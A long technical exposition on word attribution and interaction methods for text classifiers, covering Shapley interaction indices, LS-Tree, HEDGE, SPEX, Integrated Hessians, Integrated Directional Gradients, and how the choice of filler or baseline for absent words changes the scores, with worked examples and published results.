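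Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before the bank collapsed, scored 10. Credit risks received 4.04 of this, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and each of the other four headings 1.02 or less. The 95% confidence intervals for the two largest scores extended about 0.1 on either side. The two highest-scoring headings kept the same order in every run, while the three with scores near 1 often swapped places.

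Chen and Guo see the result as consistent with the bank's fate, but it is weak evidence. By their own account, the bank collapsed because of rising interest rates and a sudden withdrawal of deposits. These belong mainly in the market and liquidity category, which came second. GPT-5.2 also appeared long after the collapse, so it may have learned about it in training. Wells Fargo's report for 2024 received a 10 as well.

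For the shoe company Crocs, Chen and Guo used the previous year's text as the reference, so the scores describe changes from 2020 to 2021. The overall change was +5.33. Financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80 and company strategy 1.84, which they trace to an acquisition and the debt that paid for it. Risks from the economy contributed −0.70 as the pandemic eased. The scores' agreement with the text is more informative here, because the signs could have been wrong.

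Companies choose their own headings, so Chen and Guo also sorted the two banks' texts into a common set:

| Common heading | Silicon Valley Bank | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.10 | 3.18 |
| Market, interest rate and liquidity | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| Operational and technology | 0.99 | 1.56 |
| Regulatory and legal | 1.10 | 2.04 |
| Strategic and external | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Other | 0.21 | 0.12 |

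Under Wells Fargo's own headings, credit scored 2.16 and the mortgage business scored 1.16. These sum to 3.32, close to the new score of 3.18. The difference of 0.14 does not measure the gap between summing the scores and regrouping the text, because only part of the mortgage text moved to the credit heading.

That gap could be large here, because both banks' ratings are at the top of the scale. Suppose a report has three headings and the text under any one of them is enough for a rating of 10. Each heading then has a Shapley value of 3.33, so two of them add up to 6.67. If the company combines those two into one heading, two interchangeable players remain and each receives 5. Combining the headings would reduce the share of those risks by a quarter without changing the text under them.

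## Scores for how the words of a phrase combine

"Worth watching" scores +1 when it is treated as a single player in "not worth watching". This score combines two interaction terms: +4 between the two words, and −6 that they share with "not". Someone who wants to know whether the classifier has learned that "not" reverses a recommendation needs to see the two terms separately.

A phrase can also have a large attribution and no interaction. If a classifier adds 2 to the score for "superb" and 2 for "acting" in every context, "superb acting" has an attribution of 4 but an interaction of zero, because its score is the sum of the two words' separate effects. Ranking phrases by attribution can therefore give a different order from ranking them by interaction.

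A complete list of interaction terms is exact, but even for an ordinary sentence it is far too long to read. The methods below either combine the larger terms into scores for pairs of words, score only phrases that a parser or search procedure proposes, or look for the few terms that matter.

### The Shapley interaction index

Take two words $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other words that are already present. The joint effect of the two words is what they add together minus what each adds alone:

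$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

For "worth" and "watching" without "not", this is 5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = +4. With "not" present, it is −4 + 2 + 1 − 1 = −2. The Shapley interaction index averages the joint effect over all sets of other words:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\, \Delta_{ij}(S)$$

With three words, each context has a weight of 1/2, so the index is +1 for "worth" and "watching", −5 for "not" and "worth", and −3 for "not" and "watching".

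The phrase-as-player score of "worth watching" is also +1. The index equals the phrase-as-player score minus both words' Shapley values, each computed with the other word always absent. For "worth watching", both of those values are 0. For "not worth", the phrase-as-player score is −3, the Shapley value of "not" without "worth" is −1, and that of "worth" without "not" is +3, so the index is −3 − (−1) − 3 = −5.

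The three indices add up to −7, partly because each pair includes half of the −6 for all three words, so that term is counted one and a half times. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair a third of the term, so it is counted once. The pair values are then +2 for "worth watching", −4 for "not" and "worth", and −2 for "not" and "watching". Adding the words' own terms of −1, +1 and 0 gives the score of −4. Each word's own term plus half the value of each of its pairs equals its Shapley value, which gives −4, 0 and 0. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) prove in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* that this equality holds for every model.

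### LS-Tree: fitting word scores to a parse

Both indices use every coalition, including many that no reader would recognise as a piece of language. Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, use only the constituents of a parse tree. The inputs are a sentence, its parse and a classifier. The method runs the classifier once per node of the tree, keeping the node's words and replacing all others with a filler, and subtracts the score of the empty text. It then finds the word scores $\psi_i$ whose sums come closest to the node scores $v(S)$:

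$$\min_{\psi} \sum_{S \in \text{tree}} \Big[ v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \psi_i \Big]^2$$

Chen and Jordan use the log probability of a class as the score, but logits work the same way. If the parser joins "worth" and "watching" first, the tree has five nodes, with scores of −1, +1, 0, +5 and −4. The best fit is −3.5 for "not", +1.5 for "worth" and +0.5 for "watching". These add up to −1.5 instead of the full sentence's score of −4, because the fit doesn't have to match that score exactly.

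If the tree contained every coalition and the formula also had a free constant term, the fit would give the Banzhaf value, which averages a word's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. Its values for the example are −3.5, +0.5 and +0.5. Without the constant, which Chen and Jordan's formula omits, the fit to all eight coalitions gives −3, +1 and +1. The Banzhaf value also fails completeness, but unlike with the Shapley value, if two players are merged, their joint score is always the sum of their separate scores. Summing and merging therefore give the same score for any two-word phrase, which is +1 for "worth watching".

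To score the interaction at a node, Chen and Jordan remove all larger constituents that contain it, fit the word scores with and without the node, and measure how much those scores change. This adapts Cook's distance, which measures the influence of one data point on a regression. The signed score is +2.67 for "worth watching" and −4.17 for the full sentence. The tree thus has separate scores for the recommendation and its reversal, although it has none for "not" and "worth" as a pair. Scoring a sentence takes only about as many classifier runs as its tree has nodes.

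Chen and Jordan applied the method to four models (a linear bag-of-words model, a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT) and three review datasets (SST, IMDB and Yelp). BERT's word scores had the lowest correlation with the linear model's weights, between 0.32 and 0.48, so BERT departed furthest from adding up words. They also examined words that express contrast, such as "but". On SST, the interaction score of the constituent that joins "but" to its neighbours was 2.1 times the average for BERT, 1.7 times for the convolutional network and 1.5 times for the LSTM.

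BERT's score for the constituent around "not" was 1.7 times the average, and its score for "not" alone was 4.4 times the average. These figures are harder to interpret because they measure different things. The method defines the "interaction" of a single word as the model's score for that word, so the second figure shows that BERT treats "not" as a strong signal by itself. Chen and Jordan suspect this comes from the word's uneven frequency in positive and negative reviews.

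Interaction scores can help detect overfitting without anyone judging individual phrases. When a model was overfitted, its scores varied more on test sentences than on training sentences. A statistical test on 300 sentences from each set detected this difference without any labels.

### HEDGE: cutting where the interaction is weakest

A parser describes English grammar, which the classifier may not follow. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, derive the groups from the classifier instead. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeats three steps until only words remain:

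- For every possible cut in every current span, it computes the Shapley interaction index between the two pieces, with the other spans as context. To save time, it considers only neighbouring spans.
- It cuts where the index is lowest.
- It scores each new piece by running the classifier on that piece alone, with padding everywhere else, and subtracting the highest probability of any other class from that of the predicted class.

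The predicted class for "not worth watching" is negative. The interaction between "not" and "worth watching" is 0.74 on the probability scale, and the interaction between "not worth" and "watching" is 0.10. HEDGE splits the phrase where the interaction is weaker, so it keeps "not worth" together, whereas a parser would group "worth watching". "Not worth" scores 0.76, "watching" 0, "not" 0.46 and "worth" −0.46. HEDGE never scores "worth watching" as a span, so the explanation doesn't show that those two words alone are a recommendation.

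The published formula minimises the signed index rather than its absolute value. Taken literally, it splits the text first between words whose interaction is strongly negative, such as "dull" and "boring" when either alone would be enough for the verdict. These words interact as strongly as "not" and "worth" do, but with the opposite sign.

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, with reviews from SST and IMDB. When they deleted the top 20% of words, BERT's probability for its predicted class fell by 0.479 on SST with HEDGE's ranking, 0.464 with leave-one-out and 0.462 with sampled Shapley values. On IMDB, the drops were 0.411, 0.335 and 0.355, respectively. Leave-one-out did better than HEDGE when they deleted fewer words.

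These results provide little information about interactions, because the word scores in the test come from running the classifier on one word at a time and would be the same if HEDGE had cut the text at random. In a separate test of phrases, Chen and colleagues took the words of the top-scoring span out of the sentence and put them back at random positions. This lowered BERT's probability by 0.124 on SST and 0.103 on IMDB. For the LSTM, the drops were 0.020 and 0.050, slightly larger than with an older hierarchical method (0.015 and 0.038). Chen and colleagues did not run the same test on random spans of equal length, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from breaking up any phrase.

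Nine annotators received 100 IMDB reviews with each method's top feature, limited to five words, and guessed the LSTM's prediction from that feature. They guessed correctly for 89% of reviews with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 78% with sampled Shapley values. HEDGE may have led because a short phrase such as "not a bad" indicates the prediction better than "bad" alone, but the annotators could also use the review itself. With BERT, the most accurate of the three models, they guessed correctly for only 75% of reviews with HEDGE.

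HEDGE can group only neighbouring words. In "not, as far as I can tell, worth watching", the interaction between "not" and "worth" can therefore appear only in a span that includes all the words between them. *PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build hierarchies like HEDGE's, lists this restriction as a shortcoming.

### Sparse interactions in long inputs

A thousand-word text has about half a million pairs of words to score, even before larger groups are counted. *SPEX* (2025) relies on most of these scores being close to zero. It writes the score table as a Fourier series, in which each set of words adds or subtracts a fixed amount depending on whether an even or odd number of its words are absent. If only a few of these amounts are large, an algorithm used to decode noisy messages can find them from a limited number of masked texts. The words in a set can be anywhere in the text,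 so *SPEX* is not restricted to neighbouring words as HEDGE is.

"Not worth watching" is too short to benefit, since all eight of its Fourier amounts are nonzero. The amount for "worth watching" is +0.25, a quarter of the plain average of its joint effects, +4 and −2.

Earlier interaction methods based on Shapley values could handle about 20 inputs, while *SPEX* reports results for about 1,000. On three datasets of long texts, it reconstructed a language model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score inputs one at a time. This is evidence that the interactions are real, because the reconstructions are compared with the model's own outputs. However, some improvement is expected, since a formula with interaction terms can fit score tables that no sum of word scores can.

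Running the language model many times takes most of the computation. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of runs by fitting decision trees to the model's outputs on masked texts and then extracting the interactions from the trees, which take little computation to query. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate such methods, this gives similar faithfulness with a tenth of the runs.

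According to the critique, another test of SPEX is less convincing. It used HotpotQA, a dataset of questions whose answers require facts from several documents. The interactions that SPEX found agreed with the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. But the annotators marked only which words were relevant, not which of them had to occur together. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence for the choice of words than for the combinations, which are the reason for using SPEX.

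### Integrated Hessians

The simplest way to score interactions with gradients is to apply integrated gradients (IG) twice. The IG score of "watching" is a function of the input, so IG can be applied to that score to get a score for "worth". This second score, called an Integrated Hessian, measures how much of the attribution of "watching" is due to "worth". If a term in the model is a product of powers of the word inputs, each pair of words gets a share of the term proportional to the product of their exponents.

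For the invented network with the square on "worth", the Integrated Hessian between "worth" and "watching" is +0.25 in each direction, or +0.5 in total. The scores of all pairs and single words add up to −4. But "watching" receives +0.625 as an individual effect, although the word alone scores 0. Baniecki and colleagues describe this as leakage, in which moving both words along the same path twice mixes their joint effect into their individual ones.

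They also describe two practical problems. The method uses second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a network built only from ReLU units, so analysts often have to alter the network first. It also requires a lot of computation for long inputs.

Sum of Powers, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proposed in 2023, prevents the leakage by keeping one word fully present and computing how its IG score changes as other words are added. Baniecki and colleagues extend the idea to any attribution method and score each word's effect on the other separately. In the example, "worth" adds 1.25 to the IG score of "watching", while "watching" adds only 0.5 to the score of "worth". The pair's Sum of Powers score is the total, +1.75.

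### Integrated Directional Gradients

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, score groups of any size without second derivatives. For a group $S$, the method, IDG, takes the difference between input and baseline, sets it to zero outside the group, and rescales it to length 1. The result $\hat z_S$ is the direction in which the group's words move from fillers to themselves. IDG then averages the slope of the score in that direction along the same straight path that plain IG uses:

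$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big) \cdot \hat z_S \, d\alpha, \qquad \hat z_S = \frac{z_S}{\lVert z_S \rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $b$ the baseline and $z_S$ the difference vector before rescaling. A parse tree limits the groups to constituents, words, tokens and individual components of the embedding vectors. The dividend $d(S)$ of a group is the absolute value of $\mathrm{IDG}(S)$ divided by the sum of these absolute values over all permitted groups. The group's final value $v(S)$ is its own dividend plus the dividends of all permitted groups inside it. Sikdar and colleagues use the sign of $\mathrm{IDG}(S)$ separately, to colour a phrase as supporting or opposing the prediction.

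Suppose that words are the smallest groups and that every word vector is at distance 1 from its filler. The difference vector then has length $\sqrt 2$ for a two-word group and $\sqrt 3$ for the whole sentence.

| Group | Summed IG | IDG | Dividend | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −3.5 | −3.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| worth | −1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| watching | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| worth watching | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
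| not worth watching | −4 | −2.31 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The IDG column is the summed IG score divided by the length of the group's difference vector. This is true in general, because $\hat z_S$ is the same for every point on the path and can move outside the integral:

$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \frac{1}{\lVert z_S \rVert} \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i$$

IDG therefore contains no information about a phrase beyond the IG scores of its parts and the length of its vectors. Sikdar and colleagues present the dividend as the importance of the interaction within a group and name it after Harsanyi's dividends, the interaction terms of game theory. But "superb acting" has a positive dividend even in the classifier that only adds +2 for each word, where the words don't interact. Conversely, in the invented network without a square, "worth" and "watching" have IG scores of 0, so the phrase has a dividend of 0 despite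 its terms of +4 and −6.

Sikdar and colleagues justify IDG with eight axioms. Four concern the value function: no group of words has a negative value, the empty group has value zero, a group is worth at least as much as any part of it, and two separate groups are worth at least as much together as the sum of their values. They argue that cooperation can only help, since a player who would do harm could do nothing instead, but words cannot choose to do nothing. These axioms also fix part of the ranking regardless of the classifier, so "worth watching" can never rank below "worth".

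The other four axioms, adapted from those of plain IG, cover inputs that change the score, inputs that never change it, interchangeable inputs, and networks that compute the same function. IDG does not satisfy linearity because it divides by a total, and Sikdar and colleagues accept this.

They state that IDG satisfies all eight axioms, but it violates the one that says a group's value must stay the same when it loses an input that never changes the score. For example, a text might consist of "dull" and a comma that the classifier ignores, with IG scores of −3 and 0 and the same distances of 1. The dividends are 0.59 for "dull", 0 for the comma and 0.41 for the two together, so removing the comma lowers the group's value from 1 to 0.59. The published proof overlooks both the dividend of the larger group and the change in the length of its direction vector.

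Sikdar and colleagues tested IDG on two sizes of XLNet and a version of BERT, with reviews from SST, Yelp and IMDB. They searched for reviews with negations and show coloured parse trees for some of them. In "Nice atmosphere. Cheeseburger was not all that.", IDG marks the first sentence as positive and the whole text as negative, as a reader would expect. They don't report how often the scores match a reader's expectations.

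"Integrated Directional Gradients" (IDG) rejects deletion tests because a text with missing words is unlike anything the model has seen. The paper also says IDG has an advantage over LS-Tree and HEDGE because it evaluates the model on familiar inputs. But IDG follows the same path as plain IG, and the inputs along that path are no more familiar to the model than masked texts are.

### A test on hate speech

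*Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* (Ballestero Ribó, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Barcelona, provides the missing measurements. Ballestero Ribó trained BERT to separate hate speech from normal posts in HateXplain, a collection of Twitter and Gab posts in which annotators marked the words behind their judgements. The model classified 90.3% of the 1,376 test posts correctly. He compared IDG with plain IG and with SHAP's PartitionExplainer, whose word scores are Owen values.

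| Scores | Drop when important words are masked | Result when only important words remain | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, words | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| IG, words | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| IDG, words | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| IDG, phrases | 0.13 | 0.72 | not measured |

Higher is better in every column. IDG's word scores reflected the model least well but matched the annotators best. IDG may have reflected the model less well than IG because a word's IDG value includes a dividend for each of the 768 components of the embedding, and these dividends ignore signs. A word whose components push the score in opposite directions by equal amounts has an IG score near zero but a large IDG value.

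The differences are small, and the measure may exaggerate them. Ballestero Ribó masks every word whose share of the total score reaches a threshold, then averages over all thresholds. If a method concentrates its scores on a few words, those words reach higher thresholds than they would under a method that spreads its scores, even if both rank the words in the same order. The thesis covers one model and one dataset.

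He concludes from the last row that IDG's phrase scores capture dependencies that word scores miss. However, masking a phrase removes more words than masking a single word, so the drop should be larger anyway. He gives less weight to the levels of the parse tree with long phrases, but this does not equalise the number of masked words. Comparing IDG's scores with summed IG scores for the same phrases would be more informative, particularly because IDG starts from those sums.

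### The same pair in first and last place

The Shapley methods define an interaction by comparing the scores of whole texts, while Integrated Hessians and Sum of Powers also use the network's behaviour between fillers and words. The choice affects how strongly each pair in "not worth watching" appears to interact:

| Measure | worth, watching | not, worth | not, watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction term $m(T)$ | +4 | −2 | 0 |
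| Shapley interaction index | +1 | −5 | −3 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| Integrated Hessians | +0.5 | −2.5 | −0.75 |
| Sum of Powers | +1.75 | −4.25 | −1.5 |

When the pairs are ranked by the size of their scores, "worth watching" comes first in the top row, second by Sum of Powers, joint last by the Shapley-Taylor index, and last by the Shapley interaction index and Integrated Hessians. Much of this disagreement is unrelated to gradients, since the top three rows use the same eight scores and differ only in how much of the three-word term they add to each pair.

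The gradient methods can also give different results for two networks that score every text the same. For example, moving the square in the invented network from "worth" to "not" raises the Integrated Hessian for "worth watching" from +0.5 to +1.25, but doesn't change the Shapley measures.

For a single two-word phrase, an analyst can report the joint effect both when all other words are absent (+4) and when they are all present (−2), instead of choosing an average. This takes eight runs of the classifier, regardless of sentence length.

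## What stands in for an absent word

Seven of the eight scores in the table for "not worth watching" come from texts with at least one word missing, so the choice of filler affects every Shapley value. That choice also determines where the path of integrated gradients (IG) starts.

### Eight fillers

Suppose "worth" is absent and the other two words are present. The common choices do the following to the input:

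| Filler | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Only "not watching", with "watching" one position earlier |
| [MASK] | In the gap, the vector that the model learned for a hidden word |
| [PAD] | In the gap, the vector of the token that brings short texts up to a common length |
| [UNK] | In the gap, the vector of the token for words outside the vocabulary |
| Zero vector | In the gap, an embedding that consists only of zeros |
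| Average embedding | In the gap, the mean of all embeddings in the vocabulary |
| Neutral phrase | Ordinary words that the analyst picks, such as "not about watching" |
| Language model samples | Several complete texts, such as "not just watching", whose scores the analyst averages |

Deleting a word shifts the position of every later word. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) also uses a variant that avoids this. According to the paper's supplement, the word stays in place, so the others keep their positions, but the software sets all attention weights on it to zero and rescales the rest.

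Software normally blocks attention to [PAD]. If an analyst replaces a word with [PAD] without blocking attention, the network processes a vector that it normally skips. [UNK] marks an unfamiliar word, which is different from no word at all. Current tokenizers split rare words into pieces, so [UNK] seldom occurs in training and the model may not have learned a useful vector for it.

The zero vector and the average embedding don't correspond to any token. BERT adds a position vector to every embedding, so replacing a word's embedding with zeros still leaves some input at that position. Because the network isn't linear, the average embedding may not produce the average of the outputs that the individual embeddings would produce.

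Replacing a phrase with a neutral one makes each attribution a comparison with the neutral phrase, as when Chen and Guo compared "for this quarter" with "for this year". Filling the gap with samples from a language model keeps the text fluent, but the model can put the missing word back. A good language model will often complete "not worth ..." with "watching", so removing "watching" seems to change little. Sampling is also slow: Hase and colleagues drew ten samples per text from BERT or RoBERTa, which took more than ten times as long as any of their other fillers. In their tuning runs, drawing more samples, up to 100, did not make the predictions more robust.

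### What a new filler does to the scores

If a new filler changes only the score of the empty text, by an amount $d$, every Shapley value changes by $-d/n$, because the subset formula for each word subtracts that score once, with a weight of $1/n$. For example, if the empty text scores 0.6 instead of 0, the values for "not worth watching" change from −4, 0 and 0 to −4.2, −0.2 and −0.2.

Shifting every word's score by the same amount preserves the order of the words if the analyst ranks them by signed score. Many tests rank words by absolute value, and a shift can reverse that ranking. For example, a shift of −0.2 turns scores of +0.4 and −0.3 into +0.2 and −0.5, so the second word now ranks above the first.

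A change in any other partial text affects the words unequally. If the score of a coalition with $s$ words changes by $d$, with $s$ between 1 and $n-1$, each word in it gains

$$d\,\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}$$

and each absent word loses

$$d\,\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

[MASK] could easily have such an effect. Networks learn to use it by predicting the hidden word from its context, so a network may respond to "[MASK] worth watching" as a mixture of "is worth watching" and "not worth watching". Suppose this lowers the network's score for "worth watching" without "not" from 5 to 2, while its scores for the other combinations of words stay the same. The Shapley value of "not" then rises by 1, a third of the drop, and the values of "worth" and "watching" each fall by 0.5, a sixth of the drop.

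| Method and score of "worth watching" | not | worth | watching | The phrase "worth watching" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, +5 | −4 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Shapley, +2 | −3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| IG, +5 | −3.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| IG, +2 | −2.75 | −1 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

The phrase-as-player score, in the last column, changes sign with the filler, so a report on the same classifier and review could list "worth watching" as praise with one filler and as criticism with the other. The IG rows assume that the invented network keeps its squared term and that only two coefficients change, from +4 to +1 for "worth watching" and from −6 to −3 for all three words.

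In this case "worth" and "watching" still have equal Shapley values, because both belong to the coalition whose score changed. The values differ if the filler affects only one of the two words. For example, if "worth" on its own scores −0.5 instead of +1, the Shapley values become −3.75 for "not", −0.5 for "worth" and +0.25 for "watching".

### A fixed filler or an average over data

All the fillers in these calculations are fixed: the analyst chooses an input $b$ and puts its values in the gaps. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP instead uses the model's expected output given the words that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish three value functions, where $x_S$ stands for the words that remain:

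- With a fixed filler, $v(S) = f(x_S; b)$.
- With random fillers, $v(S)$ is the average of $f(x_S; b)$ over many texts $b$ drawn from the data, regardless of which words remain.
- With a conditional expectation, $v(S)$ is the average output over only those texts in the data that also contain $x_S$.

Consider the two-word review "utter drivel" and a classifier that returns −4 if a text contains "drivel" and 0 otherwise, so "utter" never affects its output. Suppose that a tenth of all texts contain "drivel", but half of the texts that contain "utter" also contain "drivel".

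| Value function | No words | utter | drivel | Both | Shapley value of utter | Shapley value of drivel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filler | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Random fillers | −0.4 | −0.4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Conditional expectation | −0.4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

In the last row, "utter" gets −0.8 because a text that contains "utter" is more likely to contain "drivel", which lowers the expected score from −0.4 to −2. This credit comes from how people use the two words together rather than from how the classifier works.

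Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect outside text. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. Only three of the ten features had nonzero coefficients, but the conditional method also gave attributions to the other seven, while a fixed baseline gave them zero. They warn that an auditor who checks whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

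The conditional method is a valid way to measure how much a word helps a reader predict the classifier's output, but a user who wants to know which words the classifier responds to needs one of the other two methods. The usual software often provides the second. KernelSHAP, for example, fills the gaps with words from background texts without checking whether they fit the remaining words.

Long texts raise a further problem for conditional expectations. If no other text in the data shares any of a text's words, every coalition except the empty one matches only that text. The first word to join in each order then receives the entire difference from the average, and averaging over orders gives every word the same score, whatever the classifier does. Real reviews share many single words, but a combination of five or six words in fixed positions will rarely occur twice, so the first few words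 to join still receive most of that difference.

For the diabetes data, Sundararajan and Najmi relaxed the matching rule to accept patients whose values were close but not identical. They found that the attributions then depended on how close the values had to be, and they found no clear way to choose that threshold. In text, a language model can do this smoothing by generating plausible contexts that are missing from the data, but the attributions then depend on the language model as well as the classifier.

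### Zero vector or [MASK] for integrated gradients

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues set two conditions for a baseline. Its score should be near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the input's own score, and it should contain no signal. They point out that the first condition is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph can also bring the score of a class to zero. If that altered photograph were the baseline, traces of it would appear in the attributions. Similarly, a review such as "brilliant but unbearable" might score zero, but it would be a poor baseline because both adjectives carry signal.

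For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends the zero vector, although it is not a valid input. The paper's reasoning is that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the limit of unimportance. This is plausible for the small question classifier in the paper, but less convincing for BERT, which normalises the sum of the word and position vectors before the first layer. Normalising removes most of the information in a vector's length, so a short vector no longer implies a small effect.

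De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that zeroing an input assumes the zero vector carries no information, which is a strong claim about the geometry of the embeddings. They instead learn a single vector that can replace as many tokens as possible across a whole dataset while keeping the model's output within a set distance of the original. This defines absence by its effect on the model. However, they choose the vector to preserve predictions, so it need not be neutral between the classes.

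Enguehard makes a similar objection to [PAD]. He describes its vector as untrained and all zeros, so it could lie close to a word with a definite meaning. He prefers [MASK] because it replaces all kinds of words during training, so it should ideally be equally close to all of them. Sinha Roy and Kundu also prefer [MASK], but they suspect that [PAD] fails because training has changed its vector. The two explanations can't both be right for the same model, and neither paper examines the vectors to settle the matter.

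Sinha Roy and Kundu do measure the first condition from 2017. With a single filler, the model's output was 1.36 for [MASK] and 1.40 for [PAD]. With 25 fillers the outputs were 0.05 and 0.80, and with 100 they were 0.07 and 1.12, so [MASK] comes close to zero only in longer texts. Sinha Roy and Kundu do not identify the model or the scale, but the outputs can't be probabilities because some exceed 1. Even if they were, a neutral text should score about 0.5 with two classes, not zero.

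These figures matter less for a ranking than they seem to. If the two fillers differed only in the score of the empty text, changing from [MASK] to [PAD] would lower each Shapley value in a 25-word text by 0.75/25, or 0.03, and wouldn't change their order. For IG, the scores must also add up to a different total, but how the difference is divided among the words depends on the slopes along the new path, not on the baseline output.

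### Four baselines on one model

Aghababaei and colleagues compared four IG baselines on their RoBERTa model that rates agency. They replaced the words with zeros, [MASK], [PAD] or the average of all input embeddings, and left the markers at the start and end of each text unchanged. They used 300 integration steps to rank the words and 50 to 1,000 to measure the error of the integral.

They judged the baselines in three ways, which gave different winners:

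| Test | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or keeping only the top-ranked words | zero, [PAD] and average, about equal | [MASK] |
| Model output at the baseline | zero, at most lengths | average |
| Error in the numerical integral | [MASK], with zero close behind | [PAD] and average |

In the first test, all four baselines behaved similarly, but [MASK] did consistently worse, and the difference was statistically significant. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero vector because it was at or near the top in every test. Integration error is the weakest of the three reasons because it measures how well the software approximates the integral, which an analyst can improve by using more steps.

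Enguehard found the opposite for film reviews, where plain IG did much better on RoBERTa with [MASK] than with [PAD]. Both studies used RoBERTa models, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The tasks differed, with one model producing a rating and the other a class. Tests that remove words also need a filler, and they may favour attributions computed with the same one. The results don't support a general rule that either [MASK] or the zero vector is better. An analyst should try at least two fillers on the model in question and report any words whose sign or rank changes.

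### A model trained with [MASK]

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, argues for using [MASK] in place of absent words because of how its own model was trained. The model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens. For each block of training text, the procedure picks a masking rate uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then masks each token with that probability. The model therefore sees everything from almost complete text to blocks of only masks.

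BERT's pretraining selects 15% of the tokens for prediction and replaces most of these with [MASK], while the coalitions in a Shapley calculation leave out half of the words on average. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for sentiment classification on complete reviews, so the resulting classifier has not been trained to classify masked ones.

The paper says a faithful attribution must meet two conditions, validity and agreement. Validity means that the input changes used to define the attribution are of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Agreement means that the attribution predicts how those changes affect the output. Replacing a single token with [MASK] meets the validity condition in Steerling-8B. But the paper defines a token's attribution as the drop in the output's logit when [MASK] replaces that token, which is the leave-one-out score, and then computes IG. In "not worth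 watching", the leave-one-out score for "not" is −9, while the IG score is −3.5. Using a trained mask therefore gives IG a meaningful starting point, but it does not make IG scores match the effect of masking a word.

Steerling-8B is a language model, and the argument would carry over to a classifier only if its fine-tuning also included masked texts.

### Models that have no mask

Autoregressive models, such as the GPT family, learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. Their training texts have no gaps, so they never learn a token that means "a word is missing here". Enguehard recommends [PAD] for GPT-2, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest [PAD] or the zero vector for GPT models, though both papers argue against these fillers when a mask is available. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* rejects both fillers because autoregressive models never learned to treat either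 as an absence of information.

GPT-2 was released without a padding token, so users often use its end-of-text marker instead. In training, that marker separated unrelated documents. If it replaces "worth" in "not worth watching", the model could treat "watching" as the start of a new text, which changes the input much more than leaving out "worth" would.

With Shapley values, an analyst can avoid special tokens by deleting words or substituting a neutral phrase. These are also the only options for a commercial model that accepts only text. The resulting text is readable, but it may introduce a different meaning. Deleting "worth" from "not worth watching" leaves "not watching", which could describe a viewer who gave up on the film. The marginal contribution of "worth" then includes the difference between judging a film and abandoning it. IG can also start from a neutral phrase if the phrase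 has as many tokens as the words it replaces.

### Partial sentences as unfamiliar input

Hase and colleagues raise the more general problem that a text with missing words is out of distribution, meaning it differs from the texts the model was trained on. They see it as a problem for both computing and testing explanations, since both usually involve removing words.

Training teaches a classifier to label real reviews correctly, but it does little to constrain the classifier's output for "not [MASK] [MASK]". That output can depend on accidents such as the random initial weights. Two classifiers could agree on every real review and still score the partial texts differently, which would give them different Shapley values. Users could tell the classifiers apart only by submitting texts with gaps. The argument for Shapley values over IG was that Shapley values give equal attributions to classifiers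 that agree on every text, but this holds only if "every text" includes the ones with fillers.

One remedy is to train the classifier on inputs with words hidden. Hase and colleagues add such inputs to each training batch, roughly doubling its size, and call the result a counterfactual-trained model. Their supplement reports that accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. The largest drop was from 58.8% to 57.4%, on Evidence Inference, a dataset of medical articles, while accuracy on the fact-checking dataset FEVER rose slightly, from 89.66% to 89.72%.

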